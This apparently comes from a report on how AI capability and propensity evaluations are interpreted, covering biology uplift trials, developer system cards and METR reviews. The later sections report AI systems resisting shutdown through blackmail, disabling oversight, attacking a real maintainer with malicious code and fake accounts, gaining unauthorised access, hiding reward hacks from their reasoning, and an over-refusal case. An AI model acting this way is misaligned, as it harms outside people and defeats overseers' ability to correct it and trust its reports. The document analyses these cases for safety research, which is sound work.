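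In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the comparison group. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.759. So the AI models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them 90% power. Specialists and skilled forecasters in a separate survey had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers estimated that, at the rates they found, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is higher than the one in five calculated earlier, partly because the starting rate was higher and doubling the odds from 6.6% raises the success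 rate to about 12%.

The trial rules out the uplift that forecasters expected in absolute terms, but not in relative terms. They expected a gain of 15 percentage points, while an interval for the absolute difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points. They also expected success to rise by a factor of 2.25, which is within the interval for the ratio because that interval extends to 2.62. AI did not enable a large share of these beginners to finish the work in eight weeks, but it may have doubled a small chance of success.

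After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than a planned test would be, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

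The paper's wording slightly overstates its results in both directions. The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, but the main result does not rule out more than a doubling. The discussion states that AI access improved performance at growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The p-value for this difference was 0.059 for everyone in the trial. It fell to 0.025 only when the researchers excluded people who had missed too many sessions, and they did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, so a real benefit is likely, but "probably improved" would have been more accurate.

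The researchers rightly warn against treating this trial as a worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Better-trained users, or newer models with more tools, might do better. However, the tasks left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make real projects harder.

A forum post about the trial has a title that begins *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, but the trial's result was inconclusive, not negative. The post's main argument, which is better than its title, is that beginners are the wrong people to study because experts will reach dangerous abilities first and with less help. If that is right, even a trial with thousands of beginners would not answer the most urgent question, which is whether LLMs help experts.

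Trials on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Answering questions on a screen and handling living cells are different skills, so this result does not contradict the laboratory trial. A company could make the same generation of models look dangerous or harmless by citing only one of these trials.

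Anthropic has also continued its trials with written plans. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 when the model worked as an agent. The ratio of 2.5 is nearly the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, and a fivefold uplift would again have been impossible. The number of critical failures may be more informative. Plans made with Mythos Preview had 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6.

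Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people carry out an actual attack, so developers rely on partial substitutes. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, argues that this makes the burden of proof uneven. To show that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs evidence of nearly the whole process, but a single missing step may seem enough to show that it has not. A null result from a small trial should not count as showing that a step is missing.

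### METR's trials with software developers

The same errors occur outside biology. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues at METR (2025) studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they already knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Because every programmer worked under both conditions, differences in skill mattered less than in a trial with separate groups.

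The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

This result applies to experienced programmers working on familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, though people often quote it as "AI slows programmers down". METR warned at the time that these programmers might not be representative of most software work. Beginners, or people working on unfamiliar code, might have saved time even with those tools.

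METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference.

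The follow-up also had a measurement failure, which METR found and reported. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and its estimates are likely too low. More careful statistical analysis could not recover the missing tasks, so METR decided to change the design.

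Users' beliefs about how much AI helps them can differ from its measured effect, so any safety claim that relies on asking users calls for caution. Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's programmers overrated their tools, and if the staff did the same, their answers would make the model look more capable than it is. But people do not always err in that direction. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

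## Arguing from scores to a verdict on dangerous capability

Even a sound score with an accurate margin of error does not by itself establish whether a model is dangerous. A developer that calls its model "below the threshold" is also relying on an argument that links the score to that conclusion, and outsiders can check the conclusion only if the developer writes the argument down.

### What the argument needs

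In the invented network test, the developer needed five things before it could conclude that its model was probably unable to break into a small firm:

| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 12 of 40 networks | There is nothing to argue from |
| Warrant | Experts judge that a model able to break into a small firm would get into at least half of the networks | Nobody can say what 30% means for real firms |
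| Level that would change the verdict | 20 networks | Staff can call any score low |
| Strength of elicitation | One attempt per network, with good tools | The model may be able to do much more |
| Other evidence | Outside tests, expert opinion, experience with similar models | One unrepresentative test decides everything |

A rule-out claim then has this logical form:

H → (S ≥ s)
S < s
Therefore, not H

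H means that the model has the dangerous capability, S is its score, and s is the score that would change the verdict. The first line is the warrant, which holds only if the harm requires the tested skill and the testers worked hard enough to bring that skill out.

If the model scores above s, the developer can no longer use this argument, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous, because harmless models might score just as high. To conclude that a model is dangerous, the developer needs a different warrant, namely that only dangerous models score that high. Some developers therefore set a low threshold for ruling danger out and a high threshold for ruling it in, and draw no conclusion from scores in between.

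Real warrants are rarely certain, so a version with probabilities is more realistic:

odds after the test = odds before × P(score | dangerous) / P(score | not dangerous)

Suppose a safety team starts with a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would score below the threshold only 10% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time, a low score cuts that chance to about 3%. If elicitation was so weak that even a dangerous model would score low 60% of the time, the same score cuts it only to 14%. A high score on a very easy test also changes little. If 99% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would score high, a high score raises the chance from 20% to 24%.

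A developer with good data can still lack a conclusion because one of these parts is missing. If its staff worked out a warrant but left it out of the report, they only have to publish it. If nobody has evidence connecting the score to the harm, the developer has a measurement failure and needs another study.

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, published in June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman complains mainly that the reports don't explain why the results support the companies' conclusions. His main examples are the verdicts on three models' biology capabilities.

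### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's policy has a threshold called High, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports four biology tests:

| Test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of making a weapon | None given | o3 without refusals scored above 20% at every stage |
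| 350 questions on virology experiments | Human average of 40% | o3 scored higher, as did the older GPT-4o |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | One version of o3 beat the median, and none reached the consensus |
| Questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | o3 scored between the two |

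Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on the last three tests. This overstates the results on the protocol questions, where only a version with web browsing and no refusals beat the median expert. But that version is the most relevant one, because a developer trying to rule out a capability needs to know what its model can do at its best.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that o3 did not reach the High threshold. The card leaves out which human baseline, if any, would have changed that decision, and how answers to expert questions translate into help for a novice, which is what the threshold concerns.

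OpenAI included two warnings that together weaken the verdict. It wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of the threshold, and it described its evaluations as a lower bound on what the models could do. If a model appears to be just below a threshold and may be more capable than the tests showed, the better-supported claim is that the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed it.

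*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, an outside study of models released up to April 2025, found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on a text-only version of a virology test. This is more evidence of knowledge, but it still does not show that a beginner could use o3 to do the laboratory work.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model reaches Google's threshold, which Google calls a critical capability level, if it can give an actor with few resources significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties. In its technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google concluded that the model had not reached this level because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages".

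The published scores come from six sets of multiple-choice questions, each of which Google ran 100 times with the answers shuffled. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all six. Stein-Perlman objected that Google did not compare the model with people or say what would change its mind, so readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was less capable than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was more capable.

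Google did give a warrant for these questions. They cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm, so a model that cannot answer them is less likely to be dangerous. This is reasonable support for a rule-out claim, but only when scores are low. Google reported rising scores and no cut-off, so the questions could not support its verdict.

The verdict must therefore have rested on the other part of the evaluation, in which specialists judged the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They found some answers technically precise and potentially actionable, but the model did not help with every key step. Google had good reason to withhold the answers themselves, but it also published this conclusion without the specialists' scores or a comparison with human answers.

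Google's stated reason also applies a stricter standard than its threshold. A model could help an attacker significantly without helping consistently or completely at every bottleneck. For example, it might solve two of the three hardest problems and leave the attacker to find a specialist for the third. Google's description of the model's help as "incremental uplift" over web search is more relevant to the threshold, but readers have no data to judge how large that uplift was.

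Google handled one part of the process better by comparing results with alert thresholds, which it sets well below the critical levels to leave time to react. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its safeguards. Google did not publish the threshold's value, but it did disclose how the result changed its actions.

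### Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but gave only Opus 4 the stronger safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It wrote that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern". The system card from Anthropic gives more lines and scores than the other two documents, so readers can check this claim in more detail:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
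|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of written attack plans | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
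| Designing DNA that evades screening | One design that works and evades screening | Not reached | Not reached |

Some of these results don't fit the verdict. Both of Sonnet 4's scores on the virology tasks fall in the range where Anthropic's rules call for additional evaluation. Anthropic wrote only that the model was below the threshold for ruling danger in, which is true but does not rule danger out. Sonnet 4 also exceeded the threshold on the questions with images, and Anthropic dismissed that test as saturated because an older model had done so too. The threshold may have been too low, but if so, Anthropic should have explained why beating experts was no longer a reason for concern.

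The threshold for the 33 weapons questions looks too high. A model that beats experts on half the questions is about as good as an expert, yet Anthropic set the threshold at more than 80%, which Stein-Perlman called absurd. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got the same score, so this test cannot be the reason Anthropic treated them differently. Anthropic also considered the human grading unreliable.

A commenter on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* partly defended such high thresholds on the grounds that current tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do much better on them than in real work. However, if test scores are such weak evidence of real ability, a score below the threshold is not very reassuring either. The commenter also could not see why, on that view, Anthropic considered one model potentially dangerous and the other not.

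Anthropic often pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. Anthropic gives a similar warning elsewhere in the card, when it discusses a test of creative biology and mentions a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small improvements hides the crossing of an important threshold.

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's verdict came from the trial and from biosecurity specialists at Deloitte, who probed the models for three days and found that Sonnet 4 had improved in some areas but not enough to increase harm. Anthropic could have stated its verdict more carefully by saying that this evidence was decisive and that the virology scores were inconclusive.

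### Verdicts on hacking

Cybersecurity shows how much a direct test can help. One of OpenAI's two reasons for placing o3 below High was that it did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. o3 solved 59% of them with 12 attempts at each, but OpenAI did not say what share would be sufficient.

OpenAI's second reason was stronger. OpenAI built two practice networks, one modelled on a small online retailer. Even with hints, o3 could not complete an attack on either, and it succeeded only when testers supplied part of the code. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that o3 solved none of the company's four hardest challenges and would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. This inference is plausible because a model that cannot complete an attack on a practice network is unlikely to complete one on a real firm.

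OpenAI ran only 30 trials per set-up on the retailer's network, so some doubt remains. If all 30 failed independently, the true success rate could still be almost 10% per attempt, and a model with that rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

Anthropic judged that the Claude 4 models lacked "catastrophically risky capabilities" in hacking, but its policy set no formal threshold for hacking that this judgement could be checked against. For one of its main indicators, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Sonnet 3.7.

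### Wrong, or only unsupported

Nobody has shown that any of the three biology verdicts was wrong. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to prove them right and came too late to count as support for them.

The o3 verdict appears to combine both kinds of failure. The tests did not measure help for novices, and OpenAI could have written that it was unable to rule such help out. Google's verdict contains an interpretation failure, because the reason Google gave does not match its threshold. The specialists' unpublished notes might contain enough evidence to answer the question. Anthropic's verdict on Sonnet 4 is the best supported of the three, but the sentence announcing it was too strong. These classifications are provisional because they are based on public documents.

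The lack of justification for drawing a verdict from the scores also weakens the conclusion that these models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's results "seem to suggest" that o3 had dangerous biological capabilities. The results make those capabilities harder to rule out, but the system card contains no evidence that only a dangerous model could get such scores.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether Anthropic's tests justified the stronger safeguards for Opus 4. Anthropic called the safeguards precautionary and said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Its results support that claim, which is easier to establish than that the model is dangerous. Reporting the decision as proof that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon would have been an interpretation failure.

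### Assuming that a model is dangerous

Developers soon stopped making many of these rule-out claims. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies then had to argue that their safeguards would prevent misuse. This change does not show that the earlier verdicts were wrong, because it mostly concerned newer, stronger models.

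Several 2026 documents take the same approach. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", a level in its policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability does not need to prove whether it does, so a saturated test weakens its argument less.

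Test scores also became harder to use as reassurance. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat every human expert's score on its question-and-answer tests. Results on longer tasks, where the model worked as an agent, were strong but less conclusive.

Some developers still rely on comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on tests related to biological threats. OpenAI expected this because it had not trained the model specifically on virology or on creating such threats. A comparison like this is a good reason to think that safeguards strong enough for GPT-5.5 Pro would also be enough for the weaker model, but it is not a good reason to remove those safeguards.

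A developer also has to justify where it puts the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025) explains that the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out which capabilities each would require. This connects the threshold to the harm, but the developer still has to justify using a test score to judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

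Outsiders may also be unable to check the scores. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) compared that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on private tests, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at the other two companies.

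Precaution can go too far. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's August post described Claude Opus breaking off an answer about a fictional galactic empire, and guessed that a mention of genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter. One such refusal does little harm, but a developer that assumes its model is dangerous by default can cause many of them without learning whether the model needs the safeguards.

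### Staff surveys

Developers have been slower to assume that their models can automate AI research, perhaps because the safeguards would affect their own work as well as their customers'. They still try to rule this capability out, and as their tests became saturated, Anthropic turned to its own staff for evidence.

The survey began as a small addition to other tests. In 2025, four Anthropic researchers each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, and none believed that it could fully automate a junior researcher's job. To rule this out, Anthropic had required that fewer than half of participants believe the model could do so and that their median estimate of the productivity gain be below threefold.

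Four people are too few for the first condition to mean much. If they were a random sample of the research staff, a unanimous "no" would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 53% of the staff believing that Opus 4 could do the job. Anthropic also had a set of research tasks at the time, and Opus 4 scored 0.355 on them, well below the threshold of 0.6, so the verdict did not depend on the four opinions.

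In early 2026, a survey of 16 people became the main evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold for dangerous capability. At first, three of them thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

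In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi judged that Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards, but that the company's system for ruling out danger had broken down. He added that every other developer's system was worse.

### METR's two reviews

METR examined this evidence twice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, covers the risk that Opus 4.6 might act against its users or developer and so contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was "very low but not negligible". One of its two main objections was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. (The other concerned tests of the model's intentions.)

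METR doubted that a small staff survey would reliably detect a new and worrying ability. It wanted Anthropic to make falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. It also believed testers could still build tests hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. If so, Anthropic could have reduced its shortage of hard tests by putting more effort into building them.

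One error METR learned of probably made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower.

In May, METR published its second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

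METR also gave a separate rating to each of Anthropic's main claims, but its detailed objections are more useful for telling measurement failures from interpretation failures:

| METR's objection | Kind of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance" | Measurement | Ask again with finer options |
| Only 16 people answered | Measurement | Ask more people |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Measurement | Ask again in neutral wording |
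| Staff may misjudge how much AI helps them | Measurement | Add evidence that does not depend on opinion |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Interpretation | Correct the sentence |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Interpretation, and perhaps measurement | Narrow the conclusion, or add evidence on speed |
| Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields without arguing for it | Interpretation, and perhaps measurement | Write the argument and support it with data from those fields |

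The first objection is the most damaging because someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months had to give the same answer as someone who thought the chance was 49%. No later analysis can distinguish those two views from the answers, so even 16 unanimous answers could not show that the risk was very low.

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, which was a much easier problem to fix. METR suggested writing that, after follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Anthropic was expected to correct its report, and METR removed this objection from an updated version of its review.

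The follow-up conversations are harder to classify. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, which could have made the results more reassuring. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Anthropic still had the original answers, so it could have reported both sets each time it cited the survey. However, a headline that almost a third of surveyed staff expected the model to replace researchers would have been misleading if some of them had misunderstood the question.

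METR's position is an example of a right verdict on poor grounds. It agreed with Anthropic partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use before it released the model.

### The case for judgement and secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to rely on a formula. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a representative set of research tasks might cost more, and work less well, than measuring how AI affected research inside the company. Experts can also combine weak signals that no single test captures. Judgement sometimes leads to more caution, as it did with the safeguards for Opus 4.

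Secrecy is also sometimes necessary, because a detailed account of the steps towards a weapon that a model handles well could help an attacker choose a model or a plan. Anthropic therefore withholds some thresholds and results from the public but shares its complete assessment with outside testers. In its nuclear work, Anthropic itself receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the US agency that runs the tests.

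METR's review supports some of this secrecy. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report on sabotage and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It did think Anthropic could have released part of one passage.

These arguments do not justify every omission. OpenAI could have named the human baseline that mattered for o3 without publishing dangerous questions, and Anthropic could have offered its staff a "<1%" option without revealing secrets. Expert judgement is also easier to trust when experts record in advance what would change their minds.

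### The case for transparent evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR wants outsiders to depend much less on anyone's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, where published test details are less likely to help an attacker than they are in biology.

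Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could learn from each other's methods, which legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, could help set safety standards. The public could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

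She accepts that full transparency is impossible because evaluators have limited time and companies have trade secrets. METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

For METR's May review, Anthropic privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but the public cannot weigh it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication, though it did not do so and removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

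OpenAI published o3's scores and most of the human baselines, but readers still could not tell what result would have put the model above the threshold, so more data alone would not have settled the dispute. Transparency would help more with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the specialists' assessments probably decided the verdict and other experts might have interpreted them differently.

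## Arguing from test behaviour to a model's intentions

Success in a capability test shows that a model can do the task, but a propensity test rarely shows as clearly how a model will behave outside the test. A model that blackmails someone in a staged scenario might never do so in ordinary use, and one that behaves well in every scenario might have recognised that the scenarios were tests.

How often a model acts harmfully in use depends on the situations it meets:

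rate in use = Σ_s P(s) × P(harmful action | s)

Here s is a kind of situation, P(s) is how often it arises, and the last term is how often the model acts harmfully when it does. A staged test estimates the last term for one situation, usually a rare one. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 96% of trials of a scenario that arises once in 10 million conversations. The scenario then adds about one case of blackmail per 10 million conversations, which is far from blackmailing 96% of users but still amounts to about 96 cases in a billion conversations.

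A claim about a model's intentions requires inferring what the model was trying to achieve from what it did. Different aims can lead to the same action, so even a perfect count of actions doesn't establish which aim the model had.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested AI models as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

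Each model went through the scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The Wilson interval for 96 out of 100 is 90% to 98%, but it applies only to further trials of the same scenario.

The researchers had built the scenario to produce this result. In the Transformer news article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch explained that if a model planned to email the chief executive, the team added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They closed off options in this way until the harmful one was the model's best way to avoid replacement. Lynch pointed out that the model could always have accepted its replacement.

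Anthropic acknowledged in its post that the prompts put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged models to use all of them. It also said it knew of no such case in real use, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. Many headlines left out both caveats.

### The comparison with ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) criticised the wider field of research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The excitement faded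 after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was mostly repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that attributes human mental states to models. In one study, researchers prompted models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and added that nothing else mattered. Some models then disabled an oversight mechanism, which the researchers counted as scheming. A model simply following its instructions might have done the same. A control condition without those instructions would help separate the two explanations.

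Only some of this applies to the blackmail experiments, which the paper mentions in passing. Lynch's team reported rates over many trials, so the results are not anecdotal. The criticism of mental language is stronger here. Anthropic wrote that the harmful behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". The models' written reasoning supports the claim that they worked out a plan, but it doesn't show why. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, researchers at Google DeepMind later found that Gemini sometimes treated such scenarios as puzzles. One of its reasoning traces described blackmailing the executive as the "solution". A model can treat blackmail as the intended answer to a puzzle without having any goal of staying in operation.

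The defence of staged tests is that they can prove a behaviour possible. One clear case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone. Developers can then look for the causes before the situation arises in real use. Lynch also wanted the public to see what the risks looked like. Summerfield and colleagues accept the value of looking for such behaviour, and they want stricter methods because they think the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

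This defence is sound for the claim that blackmail is possible, and the data were adequate to support that claim. They were not enough to estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because nobody had measured how often similar situations arise. Inferring such a rate from the experiments is an interpretation failure, and so is dismissing the results because the researchers had steered the model, since steering does not explain why the model chose blackmail over accepting its replacement.

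The puzzle explanation is not very reassuring either, because a model can mistake real life for a puzzle. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person who had no part in the test. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and in its reasoning it described its targets as simulated "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified this description with bad arguments. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

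### Good behaviour without good aims

A low count of harmful actions is just as easy to overread. After the incident, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The researchers also looked at the reasons that models gave in their written reasoning when they held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
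|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks on outsiders and mostly held back because it expected them to fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might carry out such attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the higher rates of OpenAI's later models. GPT-5.5's score is accurate, but on its own it is poor evidence that the model respects the limits of its task.

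Asking a model about its values can also mislead an evaluator, because the model may not act on its answers. The researchers returned Mythos 5 to a point just before its attack and edited the notes it carried forward from earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample the researchers observed. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

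The measured rate of a rare incident depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought Claude could have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three, plus a fourth that it had already added, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, and Anthropic did not present either as one.

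### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Evaluators often look for intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If a model writes that it will fake a result, that is stronger evidence of intent than the fake result alone. Training can weaken this evidence without making the model behave better.

In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

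| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that the model had mostly stopped cheating. As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, as the associated features did. The model's reasoning would have omitted about 11 hacks at the start and 46 of 126 at the end, so silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall is much larger because it is a fall in words, and the model could write fewer words about each hack.

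Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout, which suggests that the penalty had stopped the model from mentioning them in the first run. The evidence comes from a single small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

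Google avoided an interpretation failure by checking the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. If a developer kept both and wrongly announces that cheating fell by 61%, it can correct the mistake by rewriting the claim. If it kept only the reasoning, it has a measurement failure. Collecting more reasoning from the same model would not help, because training has changed how much the reasoning reveals.

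### Evaluation awareness

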